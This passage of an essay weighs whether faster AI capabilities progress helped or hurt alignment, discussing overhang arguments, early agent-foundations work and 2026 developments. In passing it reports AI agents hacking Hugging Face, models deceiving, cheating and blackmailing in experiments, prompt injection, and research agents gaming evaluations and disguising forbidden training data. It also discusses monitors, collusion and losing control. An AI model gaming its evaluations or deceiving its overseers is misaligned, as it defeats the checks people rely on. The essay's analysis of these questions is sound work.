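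That is the right value for the lost week if products like ChatGPT drive the growth of safety research, because the lost week is then a week in 2018. If safety research grows at the same pace without them, the lost week comes at the end, when Christiano says a week is worth far more.

### Is capabilities work harmless until safety falls behind?

A simpler view is that capabilities work does no harm as long as safety research keeps up. In 2005 no AI system was remotely dangerous, so there was nothing for safety researchers to keep up with, and on this view capabilities researchers didn't need to slow down.

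Christiano would probably have approved of most of the same research, but for a different reason. He treats the loss of an early year as a small harm that some later benefit has to outweigh, while someone who holds the simpler view sees no harm in it. They would therefore disagree about a discovery in 2005 that brought AGI forward by a full year without slowing anything down later, which would be slightly harmful on Christiano's view.

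The simpler view is incomplete because discoveries accumulate. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, when language models could do little harm, but developers were still using it when the models had become far more powerful. A method that is harmless when it appears may be part of a dangerous system fifteen years later, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

People may also be unable to see that safety research is falling behind until it is too late to catch up. Suppose that researchers need 30 years to learn how to control AGI and begin in 2010, so they will finish in 2040. AGI is due in 2042, which leaves them enough time, but discoveries in 2012 and 2017 each bring it forward by two years, to 2038. Nobody in 2012 or 2017 knows any of these dates, and the systems of the time seem manageable. When the problem becomes obvious in 2036, researchers still need four years, but AGI is only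 two years away.

People could still slow down at that point, and the simpler view loses much of its appeal if they don't. In *What just happened?*, Ngo compares arguments of this kind to a fund manager who admits that the stock market is in a bubble but promises to keep your money in it while prices rise and sell before they fall. The plan could work, but it is hard to carry out because it depends on what everyone else does, and everyone who follows it makes the bubble bigger.

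Two readers of Ngo's post disagreed about how much a visible problem would help. One argued that companies will work on any fault that customers and politicians can see. An example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. But this reader thought that nobody gains from making such faults appear sooner, because people have about the same amount of time to deal with them afterwards either way, and fewer years beforehand to work on the harder problems that companies ignore. In the formula, this reader assumed that b is 1.

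The other reader replied that a problem can be clear enough for a company to work on it without being clear enough for the world to stop until it is solved. That reply is even more damaging to the simpler view, which assumes that the world will stop, or at least slow down a great deal, once safety has fallen behind.

The simpler view gives the right answer in one case, when researchers can do nothing useful about safety before capable systems exist, because losing the early years then does no harm. Even then, a discovery could do harm if it also shortened the later period, so the simpler view also requires b to be no more than 1.

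### The overhang argument

Christiano's belief that b is well below 1 depends largely on the overhang argument. An overhang is a stock of unused ways to make progress that allows a sudden jump later. According to the argument, if developers use up this stock as they go along, AI arrives earlier but improves more gradually when it becomes dangerous.

The original version, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed in a 2008 debate, is about hardware. If chips improve for decades before anyone figures out how to build AGI, whoever figures it out can immediately run it on an enormous number of fast machines. If they had figured it out earlier, they would have had to start with slow, expensive machines and wait for better ones.

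The best argument for having GPT-3 in 2010 is that limited computing power would have given researchers a long time to study it before much larger models arrived. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetical operations. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, would have needed nearly four years to do them at its best measured speed, so nobody could have built a model a hundred times larger the next year. But this also means that nobody in 2010 could realistically have built GPT-3 itself, whatever algorithms they knew. Researchers then could only have sped up progress in smaller steps, and the case for those steps depends on whether they too would have led to a slower period later.

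A second kind of overhang consists of methods that people know about, or could easily discover, but have not used. Christiano applied this idea to language model agents, programs that let a language model take a series of actions on its own. If agents are weak only because hardly anyone has tried to improve them, he wrote, this creates "dry tinder". Once there is more money to be made, companies will invest heavily and find all the easy improvements at once. He granted that some research takes calendar time regardless of money, but expected more investment early to slow progress significantly later. He thought it was especially bad to leave human feedback and chain-of-thought prompting undiscovered, because developers would add them very quickly once they noticed them.

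Money can also form an overhang. Christiano said he would much prefer that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A company that already spends $10 billion on a training run cannot easily spend ten times as much on the next one. Computing budgets were growing tenfold about every 20 months, so developers who start from $1 billion can keep growing rapidly for about 20 months longer before they reach the same limit.

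One reader of Ngo's post recalled that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also discussed a "content overhang", the possibility that an AI would suddenly become able to read everything on the internet. This turned out not to matter much. Even very weak language models could learn from all that text, so there was no sudden jump when stronger ones appeared.

The same reader thought that critics often misunderstood the claim about speed. The claim is that if AI reaches a given level of capability earlier, it improves more slowly at that level because fewer chips exist then. Nobody denies that early progress also makes AI more powerful in any given year. The speed at that level matters because governments and safety researchers can do the most when nearly dangerous systems exist but fully dangerous ones do not.

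### Objections

Conjecture objected that using up an overhang is the same as advancing capabilities. It compared each advance to rolling a die that may land on catastrophe and is weighted more heavily toward it each time. It added that a model that is safe on its own may not be safe when combined with several newly discovered techniques. Someone replied that Christiano had never claimed otherwise, and that he accepted the advance had a downside and was pointing out a benefit that reduced it.

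The participant who imagined the button put the objection more precisely. Using up an overhang is obviously good only if someone would almost certainly have done so eventually, and if doing it early does not lead to further progress by attracting money or giving people new ideas. The first condition plausibly holds for something as simple as asking a model to write out its reasoning. The second is much harder to meet, because impressive demonstrations attract money.

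The only data in the exchange came from a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology and the future of AI. The researcher described two simple models of progress. In the first, technology follows a trend that depends only on time, so an unusually good system is no evidence of when later ones will arrive. In the second, there is no trend. Advances of random size happen at random times, and each one permanently adds to what came before. In the terms used here, b is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

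AI Impacts looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. This fits a b of 1 and counts against the overhang argument. But the work was unpublished and very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. The researcher favoured a third model, in which advances come from a limited supply and each discovery leaves fewer for later. That model would give a b between 0 and 1. Most of the technologies in the data were still growing exponentially, so the data would not have shown a supply that runs out only late in a technology's development.

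Ngo objects to how people use the argument. He finds it "extremely slippery" to plan on doing something dangerous now so that others will do less of it later. He says people in AI safety have defended speeding up algorithms, investment, public understanding of AI and efforts to get more out of existing models, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. He calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always whatever nobody in AI safety has decided to work on yet. He adds that some people in AI safety have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and that others are considering a large European AI project.

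The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that progress depends equally on algorithms, chips, investment and trained people, and that speeding up any one of them by a year brings dangerous AI forward by three months. Four groups each speed up a different one by a year. Taken alone, each group's b is 0.25, so a later year needs to be worth only a third more than an early one for the speedup to break even. But together the groups bring dangerous AI forward by a full year, so b is 1 and nobody gains any later time to make up for the year lost.

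Altman is Ngo's clearest example of someone using the argument selectively. Ngo remembers him arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would help prevent a hardware overhang, and says Altman made the same case in a blog post. Later Ngo heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories, which would create more of the hardware he had said was dangerous to accumulate. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. A commenter, apparently the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, remembered calling the overhang argument a terrible idea at the time, and telling people "i told you so" when the plans came out.

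Altman may have changed his mind, and the argument could be correct even if he never believed it. But the episode counts against one of the argument's assumptions. Hardware can hold AI back only if AI companies cannot or will not get much more of it, and they have tried very hard to get more. According to a comparison that Ngo quotes, five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas. Much of that investment is a response to the success of language models. If early AI progress also makes chips available sooner, there may be no shortage of them when AI becomes dangerous.

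Some of the argument's supporters have become less confident in it. One, apparently 307th, had found it extremely convincing but now thinks recent events are reasonable evidence against it. If the excitement over language models and agents had come four years later, 307th wrote, the better chips would not have made things move much faster. Suppose that the computing a company can buy for a given sum doubles every two years. After a four-year delay, companies would have started the boom with four times as much computing for their money, about the same increase as one year of growth in their budgets. The delay would therefore have put off dangerous AI by three years. That makes b 0.75, so the earlier boom was good only if a later year is worth more than four early ones.

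Other readers still defend some form of the argument. One thought that companies would have rushed to buy chips whenever a race began, and would have built up their stock even faster if the race had begun later. Another suggested that if AI development had stayed quiet for longer, researchers might have come close to AGI only when so much computing power was available that the final stage went very quickly. This reader was unsure whether earlier and more visible progress had been good on balance.

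### When AI research speeds itself up

Another objection is that AI may soon improve itself without more chips. Many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems invent better algorithms, which make them better researchers, and so on. Ngo does not expect this, but he argues that people who do can no longer defend past capabilities work by saying it used up spare hardware, since by their own account that work was leading directly to the singularity.

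A reader replied that even this process would be slower with fewer chips, because automated researchers need computers to think and run experiments. This is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how much their speed depends on the number of chips. Suppose automated researchers would take six months to produce superintelligence, and the number of chips doubles every year whatever else happens. If the researchers arrive a year early, they have half as many chips. If their speed is proportional to the number of chips, they take twelve months instead of six. The world has lost a year beforehand and gained six months at the most dangerous stage, so b is 0.5.

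But if having half the chips makes them only a fifth slower, they take seven and a half months. The world then gains six weeks, b is 0.875, and a month at that stage has to be worth more than eight ordinary months. The gain could disappear if the early progress had also led companies to buy more chips.

Another commenter thought that AI research would more likely than not begin to speed itself up before companies had used up the hardware overhang, probably during the two or three years when investment in chips was growing fastest. If so, the people who pushed AI forward to prevent an overhang chose almost the worst possible time. But this criticism applies to progress in the 2020s, and a GPT-3 built in 2010 would have come long before the present boom in chips.

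### What a year is worth in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he will also serve on its safety and security committee, which oversees the company's safety practices. His reasons suggest that he now considers time more valuable than ever. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimated a 4 per cent risk over the next year, and a 15 per cent risk over the next three, that AI capabilities will accelerate very quickly and people will permanently lose control. He warned that these figures expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

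OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano is less sure and thinks it could take from several months to several years. Once it happens, better algorithms could directly produce more and better automated researchers. He thinks the evidence, though very uncertain, suggests that this feedback might overcome both the shortage of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nine years since the transformer.

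This is hard to reconcile with the later part of his thought experiment. He had expected early progress to leave fewer easy discoveries, so that AI would advance more slowly near the end. If nine years of progress can still happen in six months, the discoveries made so far have done little to reduce the number of easy ones left. He could answer that the acceleration would have been even more sudden if people had made fewer discoveries by now.

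His new view also strengthens one part of his case, because it makes time near the end look very valuable. Nobody knows to within a factor of five how much an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk now, or would have reduced it in 2010. But suppose a year now would remove a tenth of the 15 per cent risk, or 1.5 percentage points, and a year in 2010 would have removed 0.1 percentage points. A year now is then worth fifteen times as much as a year in 2010, and progress in 2010 was beneficial as long as b was below about 0.93. If a year in 2010 would have removed 0.5 percentage points, because the few people working on the problem could have laid foundations for everyone else, the ratio falls to three and b has to be below 0.67.

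Other people in the industry also say they need more time. Christiano writes that many researchers and leaders, at OpenAI and elsewhere, have expressed concern that rapid self-improvement is incompatible with safe development, and he mentions a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Christiano wants developers to slow down as much as necessary and thinks countries would have to coordinate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. These statements are reasonable evidence that people close to the work consider the present period unusually important, but weaker evidence that anyone will use extra time well, since the same companies are still trying to automate their research.

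The public reaction has also come late. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* noted that the New York Times had recently run front-page stories about AI systems committing crimes, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Hardly anyone would have proposed such a law in 2010, and a year's delay then would have given politicians nothing to react to. Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on AI risk whom Ngo quotes, concludes that a pause would have much more effect later than earlier. He worries that a voluntary pause too soon could leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters more.

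A late year is valuable only if people can use it, though. If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in six months, human researchers will have little time to understand each new system before the next one replaces it. They might have to rely on AI systems to do most of the safety research. According to one commenter, Christiano has considered this and thinks it makes little difference to the overhang argument, because automation would speed up both safety and capabilities research. But capabilities researchers can quickly test whether a new algorithm works better, while safety researchers may have no quick way to tell whether a system smarter than they are is deceiving them.

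## Alignment research before there were capable models

Christiano's case for an earlier GPT-3 depends on the assumption that a year without capable models did little to make AI safe. Few people worked on alignment in 2005, so delaying AI progress by a year then would have added a few person-years of alignment research, compared with about thirty in 2015. Some people think those years were worth very little because researchers had nothing to experiment on. Others think they were very valuable because some of the thinking takes decades, no matter how many people join later.

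### What the early researchers produced

Until about 2012, alignment research mostly consisted of essays. After *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked which goals a Friendly machine should have. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agree. He had no method for calculating this. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Ngo admits that papers like Omohundro's contain no surprising results, but he says no other community could reliably produce such analyses or build on them.

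MIRI then turned to mathematics. Its best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it leaves no room for doubt about a digit of pi. Yet a person who has not calculated the trillionth digit might sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10 per cent. Garrabrant's group found an algorithm that assigns probabilities like this and improves them over time. It works like a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, which means it eventually corrects any pattern that such a trader could exploit. The algorithm is far too slow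 for practical use, but it proves that the problem has a solution.

Also in 2016, Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was about the machine learning of the time. They imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a vase because going around it would take longer, or closes its eyes because it gets a reward for seeing no mess. The paper covered five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing cheating on the reward, supervising a system when human attention is limited, exploring without causing accidents, and coping with situations unlike the training data. It described them in terms that machine learning researchers could test, though it solved none of them.

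### Two programs that read each other

One elegant early result is about cooperation between programs. Suppose two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other program does, so two ordinary players both defect.

If each program can read the other's source code before choosing, each could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a difference of one comma would prevent cooperation. In 2014 a group that included Christiano and Yudkowsky published a better solution. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

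Two FairBots seem to be stuck in a circle, since what each does depends on what it can prove about the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 gets them out of it. If □P means "there is a proof of P", the theorem is:

if □P → P has a proof, then P has a proof

Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find that the other was going to cooperate and would cooperate too, making P true. The code of the two programs is enough to prove this implication, written □P → P. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles. FairBot still defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the other program cooperates.

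Löb's theorem is also a problem for an AI that redesigns itself. Suppose the AI will build a successor only after proving that everything the successor proves is true. If both use the same rules of proof, the AI must prove □P → P for every statement P. But then, by Löb's theorem, it could prove every statement, including the false ones. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, and MIRI spent years looking for a way around the problem.

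Neither result has had much practical use. Companies don't use proofs to choose their models' successors, and a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code. In 2026 an early contributor to the field, whom the paper on cooperation credits with its main result, wrote that agent foundations had little connection to aligning the AIs now being developed. The contributor called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left others to judge whether it deserved funding.

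Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, thinks it will matter later. Another researcher objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any theory would need absurdly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo replied that physics must also have looked hopelessly messy before Newton, though he conceded that some fields stay messy. A third participant pointed out that very few people have tried to find such a theory, compared with the enormous effort put into improving neural networks. So the lack of useful results after at most a few hundred person-years is only weak evidence that the approach cannot work.

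The essays have had more influence than the theorems. Researchers now test models for power seeking and for cheating on rewards, which people described before any model was capable enough to do either in a worrying way. An extra year of work in 2005 might have produced another such idea, but people needed only a few of them and could come up with them without a chatbot to study.

### Nothing to experiment on

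By 2021 some alignment researchers thought most earlier work had been too indirect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) described previous efforts as work on very specialised systems, tests of one technique on part of the problem, or speculative theory. It argued that researchers needed a good excuse for not addressing the problem directly, and that they used to have one because general and highly capable AIs "were not available for investigation".

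Experiments by Askell and colleagues show how results from small models can be misleading. They tested language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before each conversation, they gave the model about 4,600 words of invented dialogue in which an assistant was helpful and polite. Larger models benefited more from this than smaller ones. The dialogue also made small models worse at tasks such as programming, while large models did about as well as before. Someone with only the small models could have concluded that good behaviour makes AI less useful. The dialogue contained no example of an assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

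This is good evidence that some questions had to wait for capable models, although Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it was building the kind of model it wanted to study. No one in 2005 could have found out how an assistant's character changes with model size. Even in 2017, Christiano's more ambitious methods needed much larger models than he expected.

*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* also argues that researchers had to wait for more capable systems before they could try to reproduce the human desire to help others. Training on people's approval teaches a model to seem helpful. People have a similar incentive to seem kind, but many of them also really want to help. According to the post, this desire requires an understanding of other people's minds that no AI had yet.

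One commenter objected that most capabilities research teaches people little about how AI works. The commenter said that an engineer whose engine performs surprisingly well learns much more by putting thermometers and pressure gauges inside it than by recording its speed. The author replied that nobody can put gauges in an engine that does not exist. Another commenter said nineteenth-century engineers had built good engines without internal sensors because they had thermodynamics, and hoped for a similar theory of intelligence.

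One participant in the discussion of Ngo's history made the same comparison, pointing out that steam engines existed for over a century before thermodynamics. They thought it would be silly to blame scientists for not producing the theory first. Someone else replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, and that an earlier engine drew on Denis Papin's research. But Black and Papin were experimenters who had real heat and steam to measure. The example therefore suggests that early research can be valuable, but not that theory alone is enough.

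One kind of alignment research could not wait for capable systems. Another commenter on the post argued that research into which kind of AGI is easiest to control is useful only if it is finished before people build the wrong kind. This makes the early years very valuable in principle, but almost nobody in 2005 expected the first general systems to be neural networks trained on text, so researchers could not recommend or oppose them.

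### Work that takes calendar time

Yudkowsky (2013) made the main argument for the early years in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He argued that Friendly AI depends on a long series of insights, each of which builds on the last, while ordinary AI research is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from computing power. Economic growth adds people and computers to both, so it gives more help to ordinary AI research, which is the more dangerous of the two. Yudkowsky wanted AGI to arrive in 2055 rather than 2035, although he did not recommend deliberately slowing the world economy.

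In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai supposed that dangerous AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while Friendly AI needs 2,000 and gets one a year. If the economy doesn't grow, dangerous AI arrives in 100 years. If it grows and work on both increases by 5 per cent a year, dangerous AI arrives in about 35 years. Either way, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then. The extra 65 years help only if something else happens in the meantime, such as a rapid growth of interest in safety, or if some of the work depends on calendar time.

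Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument needs many claims to be true at once, including that relevant AI research was already under way and that the outcome depends mainly on a theory of stable goals. Yudkowsky thought the odds were between two and four to one that safety depended more heavily on slow insights. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply from the same month, argued that growth should favour projects that are hard to divide. That objection matters less here, because a delay to AI research alone would not have slowed alignment research in the way a recession might.

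Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, described the problem more precisely in 2022. In his simplified example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of these among themselves, but the other 100 consist of four separate projects that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of the divisible work. Roughly:

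years needed = the larger of (longest project) and (total work / number of people)

With 20 people, the work takes 50 years. With 40 it takes 25, and after that extra people make no difference.

This example weakens the argument that a year in 2005 was worth little because hardly anyone was working on alignment. Each of the four long projects needs only one person at a time. Four people who started in 2005 would finish in 2030, while a thousand people who started in 2015 could not finish before 2040. But the four have to be working on the right problems, and a year when nobody works on those problems brings the projects no closer to completion.

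Soares gave several reasons to expect long projects. Some ideas in mathematics and physics seem to have required one person to think about them for years. Fields also sometimes form around slightly wrong concepts that only a new generation replaces. If alignment has to replace its concepts this way three times, a large field that forms shortly before AGI will not have enough time. He did not claim to know that 25 years was the right figure, and he guessed that agent foundations, his main example of such work, would fail. He still thought it worth trying, because work that people can divide among themselves would not be enough on its own.

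MIRI now works mostly on persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It presumably still thinks the theory would be useful, but no longer expects to finish it in time. Nobody has yet identified a long project that was already under way in 2005.

### Ord on what to do early

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in a 2014 essay when different kinds of work on existential risk are most useful. He thought technical research on a particular danger is usually better done later, because people are "nearsighted" about the distant future. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that developers have built another kind, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it much easier.

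Other kinds of work are better done early, such as changing a movement's direction before it has gone far in the wrong one, or learning a skill while there are many years left to use it. Recruiting people early also helps because they can recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might later produce a hundred hours of work. He also listed research that takes many sequential steps as a reason to start early, but he was less certain of this reason than the others. The examples he knew from business suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead, not 25.

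Ord thought it quite plausible that early technical research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that early work on growing the field or setting its direction was worth ten times as much. On those figures, three people who spent 2005 on technical research would have contributed as much as three people could in about five weeks today. If they had spent the year recruiting, their work would have been worth 30 person-years today.

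Ord added two qualifications. Early research can help a field grow by making it respectable enough to attract academics. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that if AGI arrives unexpectedly soon, there will have been little research in total, so each extra hour will have mattered more. Doing some research early is therefore sensible as insurance. In 2014 Ord thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2040.

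Ord's advice looks good when applied to the mathematical research. MIRI had prepared for a program that rewrites its own code and proves things about itself, but developers built something else. His advice looks less good for recruitment, because the most effective recruiting of those years reached Musk and Altman, who co-founded OpenAI. Ord had warned that a movement can change its values if it grows too fast, but he did not account in his estimate for recruits who make the problem worse.

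### What large models made easier

Teaching AI human values, one of the oldest alignment problems, turned out to be easier than people had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in early 2026, describes a 2019 debate between Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun about whether AI could ever learn those values. The leading systems then had learned by trial and error in games and simulated worlds. Language models instead learn from human writing, so they learn a lot about what people value before anyone trains them to behave well.

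More time for alignment research in 2005 would therefore have been largely wasted if researchers had spent it trying to write down human values. Yudkowsky and others, however, had always expected a superintelligence to understand people perfectly well, and worried that it would not act on what they value. Large models have made it much easier to tell a machine what people want, but not necessarily easier to ensure that it still pursues those goals when nobody can check.

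Researchers have also had more chances to learn from mistakes than many of them expected. Companies have released a long series of gradually better models, and researchers now deliberately build faults into models to test ways of detecting and repairing those faults. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

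Other researchers are less reassured. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said that "we're still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models are not really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that methods for using weaker AIs to help supervise stronger ones had worked better than he expected, but that much of this would stop working once models were far more intelligent than people. Models have also deceived, cheated and blackmailed in experiments. Some of these experiments were designed to produce bad behaviour, so they are better evidence that it can happen than of how often it does.

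Capable models have also created problems that early researchers could not have studied in any detail. One is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document it was only supposed to read. A researcher in 2005 could have imagined something similar, but could not have found out which defences work on a language model.

### Whether safety is falling behind

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post by an alignment researcher, argues that more capable models have also become better aligned by several measures, but not fast enough to make up for the greater damage they could do. Models still cheat, say untrue things and give in to determined attacks. Humans can no longer supervise everything models do, but alignment has continued to improve because models can monitor other models without much sign of collusion.

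That was in March 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When a reader of Ngo's history wrote that technical AI safety had become surprisingly good, Ngo replied that this seemed "pretty bizarre in the wake of all the autonomous hacking incidents". The reader answered that the incidents showed a problem with current systems and company culture, but did not prove the underlying research was useless.

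A study from August 2026 gives a better idea of which work could wait. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 one fault at a time to correct in a small language model. The ten faults included deception, flattery, cheating on rewards and prompt injection. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor. They then used the results to choose another method, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

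Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 60 to 80 per cent on a test of honesty closes half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined several tests for each fault, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the best-scoring methods also worked on a test that the agents had not seen, and their benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

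Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Together they covered seven of the faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for each. At $4 an hour per agent, this cost about $130 for a team of five, excluding the processors, while each researcher received $150 an hour. The comparison is unfair to the researchers because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents would still be much cheaper after a generous correction.

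In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a test of all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some training of this kind, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same type of test, so the result does not show that Anthropic's other work is nearly unnecessary.

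This is close to what Ord predicted about later tools. A year spent in 2005 on a problem that agents can now make progress on in an afternoon would have been worth very little. Earlier research still helps the agents, since they did worse in a test when they had no literature review. But they built mostly on methods from the last decade, which nobody could have developed for language models in 2005.

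The study gives less reason for optimism about Soares's long projects. Chen and colleagues chose faults that they could measure, and they excluded work such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because some faults will appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each test will take much longer. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance, but some tried to disguise forbidden training data. People could detect the cheating because they knew what a correct result looked like, which they might not know for a new theory of how to control a superintelligence.

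So safety seems to be lagging mainly on problems that people cannot yet measure, which are also the ones most likely to take a long time to solve. This is some evidence that early years of research are valuable, but it would be much stronger if the early theorists had made progress on those problems.

### Whether people would have used a delay

If language models had arrived ten years later, researchers could still have studied them then, and theorists would have had more time beforehand. But that time would have helped only if the theorists had kept working and the field had kept growing without capable models to study.

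Before AI was impressive, the field grew by about 15 per cent a year, from a handful of people in 2000 to about 30 in 2015. From then until 2025, it grew at least twice as fast. The early figures are too uncertain for a precise comparison, but they suggest that capable AI sped up the field's growth and was not its only cause. If AI progress had paused for a year around 2015, the field would have gained about five people at the slower growth rate, or none if its growth depended entirely on visible AI progress.

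People outside the field often waited for visible progress before taking warnings about AI seriously. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and found that most conversations were about AI. He worried that speculation about a nonexistent technology was distracting a good movement from helping poor people and animals. In 2026 he wrote that he had been extremely wrong. He had doubted the warnings partly because mainstream computer scientists and financial institutions did not seem concerned. Several people he met at the conference were persuaded sooner, and some went on to do important safety research, but even they had already seen the first successes of deep learning.

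Governments might not have used the time either. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* doubts that governments would use a pause wisely even in 2026, when they have powerful systems to respond to. In 2005 they would have had less reason to act.

Karnofsky took eight years, from 2007 to 2015, to act on MIRI's warnings, which is the best example of a delay that nobody used. According to Ngo, Karnofsky changed his mind after prominent people, including some machine learning researchers, responded well to *Superintelligence*. If those researchers took the book seriously partly because neural networks had started to work, delaying deep learning by a year might only have made Karnofsky take nine years instead of eight.
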